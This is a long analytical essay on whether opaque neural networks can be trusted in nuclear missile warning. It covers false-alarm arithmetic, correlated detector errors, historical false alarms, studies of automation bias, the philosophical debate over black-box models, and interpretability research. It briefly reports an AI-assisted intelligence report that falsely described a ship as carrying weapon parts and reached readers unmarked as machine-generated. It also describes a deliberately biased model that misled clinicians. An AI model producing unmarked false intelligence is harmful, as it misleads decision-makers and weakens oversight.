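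Developers can also examine the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that each test for one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected both cues in a popular COVID-19 collection and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The missile model's developers could similarly cut the launch pad and the sky above it out of every training picture, then train a small network on the rest. If it still picked out the launches, the data would contain another cue, though this wouldn't show that the large model uses it.

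### Cues that people had not noticed

A cue that puzzles human experts may still be real. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. The predictions could be checked against patient records, without relying on a doctor's reading of the image. A second team later trained its own network, which performed well above chance on photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Despite their warnings, Kauffmann and colleagues also credit unsupervised learning with uncovering new subtypes of cancer.

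If the missile model's developers had rejected every cue that analysts couldn't recognise, they might have thrown away a useful signal, such as a brief pattern of heated dust that an engine could leave and that no analyst has learned to see. A cue is a shortcut if its link to launches doesn't hold in the places and conditions where the centre will use the model. Whether analysts recognise a cue is useful evidence about this, because people often know why a plume accompanies a launch and a camera's stripes don't, but it isn't the only evidence.

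The same cue can be valid for one question and a shortcut for another. Suppose a network can correctly identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If men in a certain city catch COVID-19 more often, using sex as a cue will also improve the network's COVID-19 predictions there, even though it has found no sign of the disease in the lungs. The doctor already knows the patient's sex and may count it twice, once directly and once through the network's prediction.

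An unfamiliar cue therefore needs stricter testing than a plume does. Suppose the developers find a feature that no one can name, active in 60 of 70 launch images and in almost none of the others. They can test it on new launches and check whether it also separates launches from quiet pads within each sensor, season and site, which would rule out the coincidences in the imagined table. But they can't easily edit it out of a picture, because they don't know what to edit, and they can't predict when an opponent might remove or imitate it. The analysts know enough physics to say when a plume should be visible and what else could look like one.

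## What an unexplained missile alert is worth as evidence

Warning officers seldom have to judge a missile alert from a single picture. In the United States, satellites with infrared sensors first look for the heat of a rocket engine, and radars on the ground then pick up the missile itself and track its path. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), processing units compare the data with preset thresholds, such as those for a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and the system raises an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources before anyone decides what to do.

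The second sensor is useful because heat sensors and radars make different mistakes. Sunlit cloud can trigger a satellite's heat sensor, but it doesn't return the radar echo of a missile in flight. In 1960 the rising moon set off an attack warning at an American radar in Greenland, but a satellite's heat sensor would have detected no rocket engines.

Waiting for the second sensor takes time because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, several minutes into a flight of about half an hour. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that U.S. leaders might have less than 20 minutes after the first detection to decide whether to retaliate. The officers have to complete their own checks within that time.

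Even a confirmed launch may not be an attack, since states also test missiles and put satellites into orbit. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat. The duty officer with the 0.94 alert faces the easier problem of deciding whether there was a launch at all.

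### What is in use and what is only proposed

Automation in missile warning is decades old, and most of it follows rules that people wrote. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), early-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. An engineer can look up which rule in such a system produced the alert. NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, also has a newer system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

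The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where 30 specialists gave a similar account. They said that AI is already used in early warning and signal processing, and that the United States uses rule-based AI and is probably exploring machine learning. They knew of no official metrics for judging proposals to add more AI.

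Some of those proposals are ambitious. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force that would filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Bids were due in September 2026 for the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon project to combine satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into alerts about missile and space threats. Each alert is supposed to come with a confidence score and "transparent reasoning", and new data should reach the display within five seconds. The output would go to other machines as well as to people (Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026).

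A solicitation isn't evidence that anyone can build what the Pentagon wants to buy. If the reasoning came from a deep network, officers would need to know whether it was faithful to the network's actual computation, and five seconds is far too short for the tests that could establish this.

Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command. But much of the system is classified, so they often have to infer. For example, they expect AI in one Navy data link, although its manufacturer doesn't mention any. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense for now, with some work continuing in areas such as cybersecurity. Their account fits better with a remark from the workshop that much of the existing equipment is too old to support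 AI in operations.

The missile model is an invented case, although published warnings come close to it. The Federation of American Scientists lists detecting military hardware in satellite images as a possible use of AI in nuclear command, and separately lists the lack of explanations among AI's known weaknesses. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, warns that a single wrong output could misidentify a natural phenomenon as a missile. These warnings describe possible errors rather than an actual incident.

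### One alert in eleven

Suppose one scene in 10 million shows a launch, and the missile model detects 99 percent of launches and raises one false alarm per million scenes without a launch. That false-alarm rate would be extremely low for an image classifier. Over 10 billion scenes, the model would flag 990 of the 1,000 launches and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be real.

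The same calculation in terms of odds shows where the number comes from:

$$\frac{P(\text{launch} \mid \text{alert})}{P(\text{no launch} \mid \text{alert})} = \frac{P(\text{launch})}{P(\text{no launch})} \times \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{launch})}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{no launch})} \approx \frac{1}{10^7} \times \frac{0.99}{10^{-6}} = 0.099$$

Launches are so rare that the odds before the alert are 10 million to one against. The alert multiplies the odds of a launch by 990,000, which makes it very strong evidence, but the odds are still about ten to one against.

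The officer could correctly read a score of 0.94 as a 94 percent chance of a launch only if the model's scores were accurate during training and launches were as common in the scenes it monitors as in its training images. Suppose half of the training images showed launches. A score of 0.94 would then correspond to evidence of 0.94/0.06, or about 16 to 1, in favor of a launch. If only one in 10 million monitored scenes shows a launch, evidence of that strength leaves a chance of roughly 1 in 640,000. The 9 percent figure is much higher because it assumes that the developers set the alert threshold high enough to produce only one false alarm per million scenes.

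The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If intelligence reports gave good reason to expect a launch in one scene in 10,000, the same alert would be 99 percent likely to be real. In a crisis the officer might well believe the rate was about that high, but nobody can measure the base rate for a crisis that has never happened before. The false-alarm rate could also rise, for example if conventional strikes set fires near the launch pads.

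### When the second detector makes the same mistake

Suppose a second detector examines every scene that the first one flags. It also catches 99 percent of launches, but raises one false alarm per thousand scenes. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 980 of the 990 real alerts and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. An alert from both detectors is then 99 percent likely to be real, even though the second detector's false-alarm rate is a thousand times the first's.

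Suppose instead that both detectors respond to glare, so the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. It then confirms about 5,005 of them, and the chance that an alert from both detectors is real falls to 16 percent.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats because of a common cue | Chance that an alert from both is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
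| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference. Over 10 billion quiet scenes, the second detector raises about 10 million false alarms of its own, so another 5,000 that it shares with the first would not noticeably change its measured error rate of one per thousand.

The developers could test the second detector on the first one's false alarms, but those are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that the second repeats fewer than 1 percent of them, they would need about 300 false alarms without the second repeating any. At one false alarm per million scenes, collecting that many would take about 300 million scenes.

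If the developers knew which cues each detector used, they might not have to wait. If they found that both had a feature for bright, narrow shapes, and that changing this feature changed both scores, they would know that the errors were probably shared. When both networks are opaque, the officer can't tell whether the first or the fourth row of the table describes her situation.

Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That should help if the errors come from quirks of one dataset. It helps less if the same coincidence appears in all the datasets, or if the networks are given the same image of sunlit cloud. Radar is a better second detector because it doesn't receive sunlight, and engineers can know that without understanding the networks.

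Combining sensors in one model could lose some of this advantage. If a single network takes in the infrared picture and the radar track and returns one score, it may have learned to let a strong heat signature outweigh a missing radar echo. The officer would then have only one assessment, even though two sensors feed the system. She could get a second by looking at the radar data herself, so the centre should keep a radar display that bypasses the network.

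### What testing can establish

Developers who can't explain a model can still count its errors. If its true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent scenes is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per million, they need

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

That requires 3 million quiet scenes with no false alarms, or about 4.7 million if there is one. The count should restart after retraining, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model with nearly equal test scores can behave differently under new conditions.

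A satellite that takes a picture every ten seconds collects 3 million scenes in less than a year. But pictures taken ten seconds apart are almost identical, and the formula treats each one as an independent trial. If false alarms depend on cloud and sun conditions that change about once an hour, the 3 million pictures amount to about 8,300 independent trials. If there were no false alarms in that time, we could conclude only that fewer than about one hour in 2,800 produces one.

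The scenes must also represent those the model will process in use. A year of pictures covers only one late September, when sunlight arrives at particular angles, and may include no example of a scanner fault that appears the next year. More satellites would add pictures faster, but many would show the same weather.

Even a perfectly run test of this size supports only the 9 percent figure. For the missile model's alerts to be 99 percent reliable without a second detector, its false-alarm rate would have to be one per billion. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion clean scenes, or about 950 years of pictures from that satellite. If there are two detectors and their errors are independent, the developers need 3 million scenes for one and about 3,000 for the other. Independence makes the test practical, so the developers need a reason other than the test results to believe the errors are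 independent.

Missed launches are harder to study. About 300 launches without a miss would support a detection rate of 99 percent, and space launches and missile tests could supply that many over time. But there has never been a large nuclear attack to test a system on. Higgins warns that AI could fail in a real attack for this reason, and Saltini notes that developers would have to rely on synthetic data. Simulated images are useful for finding faults, but a good result on them partly reflects how well the model fits the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulator. An attacker may also choose a time or method they did not anticipate.

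### Why people doubted earlier alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 bunker, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles and refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov later told the BBC that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had passed the warning up the chain of command.

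Petrov gave further reasons to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He knew the satellite system had gone into service in a hurry and was not fully reliable. Ground radars, which reported to a different command centre, showed no missiles. He admitted he had acted partly on a gut feeling.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert differed in strength. He thought a real attack would involve more missiles, but this depended on what he had learned about American war plans, and an attack meant only to kill the leadership might have used very few. The lack of a radar detection was better evidence because sunlight on clouds could not have affected the radar, but it meant little in the first minutes because radar can't see over the horizon. Nobody can know whether his decision prevented a retaliatory strike, as Arab News says it did, because his superiors might also have waited for the radars.

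The American system produced similar scares, which the U.S. General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* On 9 November 1979, displays at several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

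On 3 June 1980 the displays showed missiles again, but the number of missiles kept changing without any pattern and differed between command centres. The sensors again reported none. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had been putting false numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

The officers in 1979 and 1980 could get the sensor data without going through the part that had failed. In 1980 the failure was also recognizable, because the missile count jumped about in a way that no real attack would cause. A neural network's mistakes need not look odd. The missile model could return a steady 0.94 for glare on a metal roof and send the same number to every screen.

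Petrov also knew something about his system's weaknesses. The missile model's developers could give the officer a list of errors found in testing, such as false alarms on gas flares, but they can't list the other kinds of scenes that would fool it because they don't know which cues it uses. In 1983, a warning that the satellites were sensitive to sunlight would have been more useful to Petrov than an accurate error rate.

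### How people use a machine's advice

Petrov's doubt may have been unusual, because people tend to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. This tendency, called automation bias, affects experts as well as novices. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 percent to under 50 percent.

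In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's wrong answers. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

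A larger experiment on clinicians is closer to the officer's situation. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The clinicians mostly failed to act on heat maps showing that the biased model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. With the maps, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

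Explanations did help in some other experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with an AI's advice. They found that explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued from earlier studies that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. People can verify a path through a maze by following it, but a glowing patch on a satellite image usually doesn't let them verify a missile alert, because it doesn't show whether the brightness came from exhaust or from a roof.

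Adding a person doesn't reliably improve on the machine either. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An officer who is worse than the missile model at reading images may therefore reduce accuracy by overruling the model based on the image alone, though she might still improve accuracy by using information the model lacks.

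There is less research on security decisions. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Saltini describes two crisis exercises with specialists from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of the specialists preferred traditional warning systems to AI. They were more likely to trust AI advice that agreed with what they already believed, and younger specialists trusted AI more. These observations were not controlled measurements, but they suggest that an officer who already expects an attack would be the least likely to question an alert.

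None of these studies tested warning officers on shift, who have more training and know how much harm a mistake could do. An unusually large share of the officers' alerts may also be false. If ten of every eleven are false, as in the illustrative calculation, an officer may start to dismiss them all and be slow to believe a real one.

A mistaken AI output can also reach the person who has to act on it without being identified as AI-generated. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* reports that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that U.S. forces nearly boarded it. One defence specialist quoted in the article said an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report. Few details are public, and the outlet is partisan. But if the account is right, later readers may have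 mistaken a chatbot's claim for a human analyst's finding, and so had no reason to check for the errors chatbots typically make.

### What a human check has to add

The officer's approval works like a second detector. Suppose she looks at the same picture as the model and approves 98 percent of real alerts and 95 percent of false ones. Her approval multiplies the odds of a launch by 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, which raises the chance that the alert is real from 9.0 to 9.3 percent. If she approved only half of the false alerts, the chance would rise to 16 percent, about the same as with a second detector that repeats half of the first one's errors. To reach 99 percent, she would have to approve only about one false alert in a thousand, and she is unlikely to manage that by studying the picture longer.

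Her check becomes useful when it uses evidence that the model's error could not have affected. She could ask whether the radars are tracking a missile, or whether a satellite at a different angle detects the same heat, since glare depends on the viewing angle. She could also call the sensor station, as the officers did in 1979, and ask whether the instrument is working.

An explanation from the model can make these checks faster even if nobody has proved it faithful, just as a heat map could help the developers find a faulty scan line. If the explanation is that a plume is rising from a certain pad and drifting east, the officer knows where to point another satellite and what to look for. If the explanation is wrong, the other satellite will probably find nothing there, but the officer could then miss a real launch elsewhere in the picture.

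Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to their own answer first, or wait before seeing the AI's, than when they received the advice with an explanation. The participants liked these procedures less. At the warning centre, an analyst could record what she sees in the picture before the score appears on her screen. That would at least stop the score from influencing her, though she might still misread the glare as the model did.

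To measure whether its officers add anything, the centre could replay old false alarms and recorded launches in a training room and count how many of each they approve. The mix should include convincing false alarms, because officers who reject only the obvious ones will appear better than they are. The training room must have no connection to the live displays, because test data reached live displays in 1979 and caused a false alarm. Regular practice without the model could also help officers keep their skills, since a concern raised at the Federation of American Scientists workshop was that people lose skills they leave to machines.

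All of this has to be ready before an alert, because the officer won't have time to arrange it afterwards. If the radars have had time to detect a missile but haven't, that is strong evidence against a launch, while a matching radar track would make a launch almost certain. If she has only the picture and the 0.94, she should report that the chance of a launch is still about one in eleven by the centre's figures, and that no independent sensor has confirmed it.

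## Whether a model should be understood before it is used

The officer can report a chance of one in eleven without knowing what the model reacted to, because that figure comes from the centre's estimates of how often launches and false alarms occur. Some critics of opaque models would say that this isn't good enough, and that the centre should never have given such a model a part in the decision. Their argument has three premises:

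1. A high-stakes decision needs justified reliance, which means that people must have good grounds for trusting whatever they rely on.
2. Reliance on a model is justified only if people can check its reasons.
3. People cannot now check the reasons of a deep transformer.

If all three premises are true, people should not act on a deep transformer's output in high-stakes decisions unless they have other evidence strong enough to settle the matter. The argument still allows the centre to use the missile model to choose which pictures an analyst looks at first. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, so the debate is about the other two.

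### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the second premise in 2019 with examples from medicine, where a randomised trial can show that a drug helps without showing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

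London adds that treatments with persuasive explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent a recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. There were also sensible reasons to give beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group.

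London thinks accuracy should come first where knowledge of causes is patchy, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". His point applies to the warning centre too. If it rejects the missile model, it still has to rely on older software and human analysts, and these may miss more launches or raise more false alarms than the model would.

Both sides can cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have turned away some of its most vulnerable patients.

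London replies that such a model is accurate for one task, predicting deaths under normal care, and that hospitals should use a model only for the task on which they have tested it. That is sound advice, but someone first has to notice that the tested task differs from the intended one. Caruana's team noticed because one of the models was a list of rules, and anyone could read the rule about asthma. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern.

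The comparison with drugs also depends on having many similar cases. A trial can enrol thousands of patients, treat half of them and count the deaths in each group. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out another difference, that aspirin's mechanism stays the same while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Even an algorithm that never changes can become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. If the factory closes and the risk disappears, the algorithm starts to overdiagnose the people who live there. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who recovered from unnecessary surgery looks like one whom surgery saved. The missile model could similarly become unreliable if a country switched to a rocket fuel with a different-looking plume.

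| | Drug or diagnostic tool | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases available for testing | Thousands of patients | Many quiet scenes, some test launches, no large attack |
| Attempts to defeat it | Rare | Likely, from an opponent with a strong motive |
| Worst result of a single error | Death of a patient | Nuclear retaliation against a country that did not attack |

London's argument therefore applies to only part of what the missile model must do. Within the limits already described, the developers can measure false alarms on quiet scenes much as a trial measures side effects, but they can't do the same for missed attacks or for false alarms in a crisis unlike any on record.

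### The charge of a double standard

Another objection to the second premise is that people don't meet its standard either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, criticise a UK House of Lords committee for proposing that an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They doubt people can do this. A judge may settle on the outcome that seems fair and look for precedents afterwards, and a loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well an applicant is dressed.

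Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explanations based on physical make-up, on design, and on beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends accept that explanation without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be given at the same level. In their view, demanding to see the inner workings could keep accurate systems out of the fields that would benefit most.

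In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises before arguing against it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second of these is doubtful when a mistake could start a war, because people with two opaque sources of advice may reasonably want both to improve. Armed forces already take this attitude to humans. Under the two-person rule in American nuclear forces, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon, however trustworthy they have proved.

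People may also overestimate how well they understand one another. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think this is why the public objects to opaque algorithms but not to opaque judges and doctors. Asking people for reasons can still be useful, because the officer can check an analyst's reasons against the picture.

The officer can also ask the analyst further questions. A network is easier to test in one respect, because its developers can remove the metal roof from the picture and run the same model a thousand times, while an analyst would remember the first version. But an analyst can bring in facts from outside the picture, such as a report that the pad is under repair, and the officer has a lifetime's experience of how people make mistakes. Analysts also differ from one another, whereas if every warning centre uses a copy of the same network,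 all the copies will make the same mistake on the same picture.

The other common reply is that people can be held responsible for their decisions. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and are still responsible for how they use them. The officer could be responsible for her use of the missile model in the same way. But a doctor can rely on engineers who understand the scanner and can find out what went wrong with it. If the missile model mistakes glare for a plume and nobody could have known it would, blaming the officer does little to prevent the next mistake. The people who approved the model would bear more responsibility, because they chose to rely on it without knowing which cues it used.

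The double-standard charge is therefore a strong objection to demanding a complete account of how a model works. But the officer still needs something they can check.

### Reliability in place of reasons

Durán and Jongsma propose a different basis for trust, called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations. According to this view, people are justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the process step by step. Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a process is reliable, and the missile model's developers could look for each:

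- Verification and validation compare a program's results with known solutions and with measurements. The developers could use labelled images for this.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result depends on accidental features of one model. Training ten copies from different random seeds would be one such test.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use would be short for a new model.
- Expert knowledge would come from image analysts, missile engineers and the people who maintain the satellites.

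Durán and Jongsma argue that explanation programs can't establish trust in a model on their own, because they are programs too. If a heat map is supposed to justify trust in the model, something else has to justify trust in the heat map. Their warning applies to the heat maps that hardly changed when researchers randomized the network's weights.

But the regress stops once people can test an explanation's prediction on the model itself. When the researchers swapped Texas features for California ones, Claude's answer changed to Sacramento, and this evidence didn't depend on trusting their transcoder. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The experiments on clinicians described earlier give that claim mixed support at best.

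The uses that reliabilism permits depend on how "reliable" is defined. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which restates the view, starts by defining a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. That standard is too weak for rare events, because a program that always answered "no launch" would meet it. The missile model would also meet it, although ten out of eleven of its alerts are false.

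A reliabilist can answer that it is the alerts that must be reliable, but their error rate may be much higher when the sun is low over metal roofs. Philosophers call this the generality problem: one case belongs to many classes, each with its own error rate, and the reliabilist has to say which class counts. Knowing what the model reacted to can help with that choice, and so improve a judgement about the model's reliability. If the developers knew that it used brightness, they would want its error rate in glare rather than its average over all weather.

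Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, because they count transparency as evidence for reliability. Véliz and colleagues noticed a tension in Durán and Jongsma's paper, which says that reliabilism doesn't require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary.

They also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. In their example, an algorithm predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Two doctors trust the prediction, but one gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In missile warning, an operator could justifiably believe that a launch had occurred and still not know whether it was an attack or how to respond.

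The second premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that relying on a model requires either reasons that people can check or a good record on cases like the present one. Blackman reaches a compatible conclusion in a review of the debate in medicine, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

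Explanations also matter for a practical reason, even when a model has a good record. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. A model that clinicians ignore can't help patients, however well it did in tests.

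### Whether the reasons are out of reach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defended a strong form of the third premise in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that more than a decade of attempts to explain networks through their small parts had predictably produced little of practical use. A large model, like the weather or a brain, is a complex system whose behaviour may not reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of it. They prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns of activity spread across the whole network and learning to control them.

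Part of their evidence came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported in early 2025 that simple probes had detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The team also deprioritized further work on the autoencoders.

Their argument is persuasive against the hope of explaining an entire model, but an explanation of one output can be much shorter. Explaining the Dallas example took only a few groups of features, although the same method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. A short description of a huge system can also be accurate if it uses the right concepts, as when we describe a glass of water by its temperature.

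Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he set his company the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If Anthropic succeeds, it could reject a faulty model before anyone used it. But the officer would still have no explanation of tonight's 0.94, and her image might involve a problem that went undetected.

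Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* shares Amodei's view that interpretability is in a race with the growing intelligence of models. Goodfire is optimistic because researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists studying a brain cannot do. It also guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so much of the field may be unexplored. But it acknowledges that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can eventually be explained.

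*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a middle course. DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and planned instead to choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest method first. For the missile model, this might mean a probe that warns when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The warning could prevent a mistake even though it doesn't explain the score.

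An explanation that satisfies a developer may also fail to satisfy anyone else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares interpretability with the inspection of nuclear missiles. Under a treaty between Washington and Moscow, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

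The third premise is true if checking a model's reasons means fully explaining its computation, or explaining tonight's alert within minutes. It is too sweeping if it means that nothing can be checked, because the developers could spend months before the centre starts using the model testing particular suspicions, such as whether it relies on glare or on one sensor's stripes. They would learn some of its reasons, but might miss the ones that matter on a given night.

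### Models that are readable by construction

Rudin, whose dilemma about explanations came up earlier, would avoid the problem by building models that people can read. Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, the following rules were about as accurate:

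- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict one if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defendant can find the rule that applied to him and point out if the court has his age wrong. The rules may still be unfair, since arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, but everyone can see them. Rudin reports that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tabular data with meaningful features.

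Satellite images are harder because a pixel has no such meaning. "Pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.7" is not a reason in the way that "more than three prior offences" is. A readable image model first has to identify objects such as plumes from the pixels, and deep networks are good at that step.

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. Such a model could show the officer that a bright patch resembles the plume in a particular launch photograph. But it compares the patches using vectors from a deep network, so they might match because both show exhaust or because both have stripes from the same sensor.

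Researchers have recently tried to make transformers themselves more readable. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

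Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the activations instead of the weights. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each. For each token, a layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$\text{output} = W_2\,\mathrm{Top}_8(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x))$$

Because so few neurons can be active at once, each has to specialise. The researchers trained the model on short children's stories and tested 100 randomly chosen neurons. A language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which new passages activated the neuron.

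| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the improvement is large. Most of it comes from sparsity, since the ordinary model of the same width improved little. But a vague description can pass this test, just as it can pass Goodfire's comparison with random text. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 neurons themselves, and each responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

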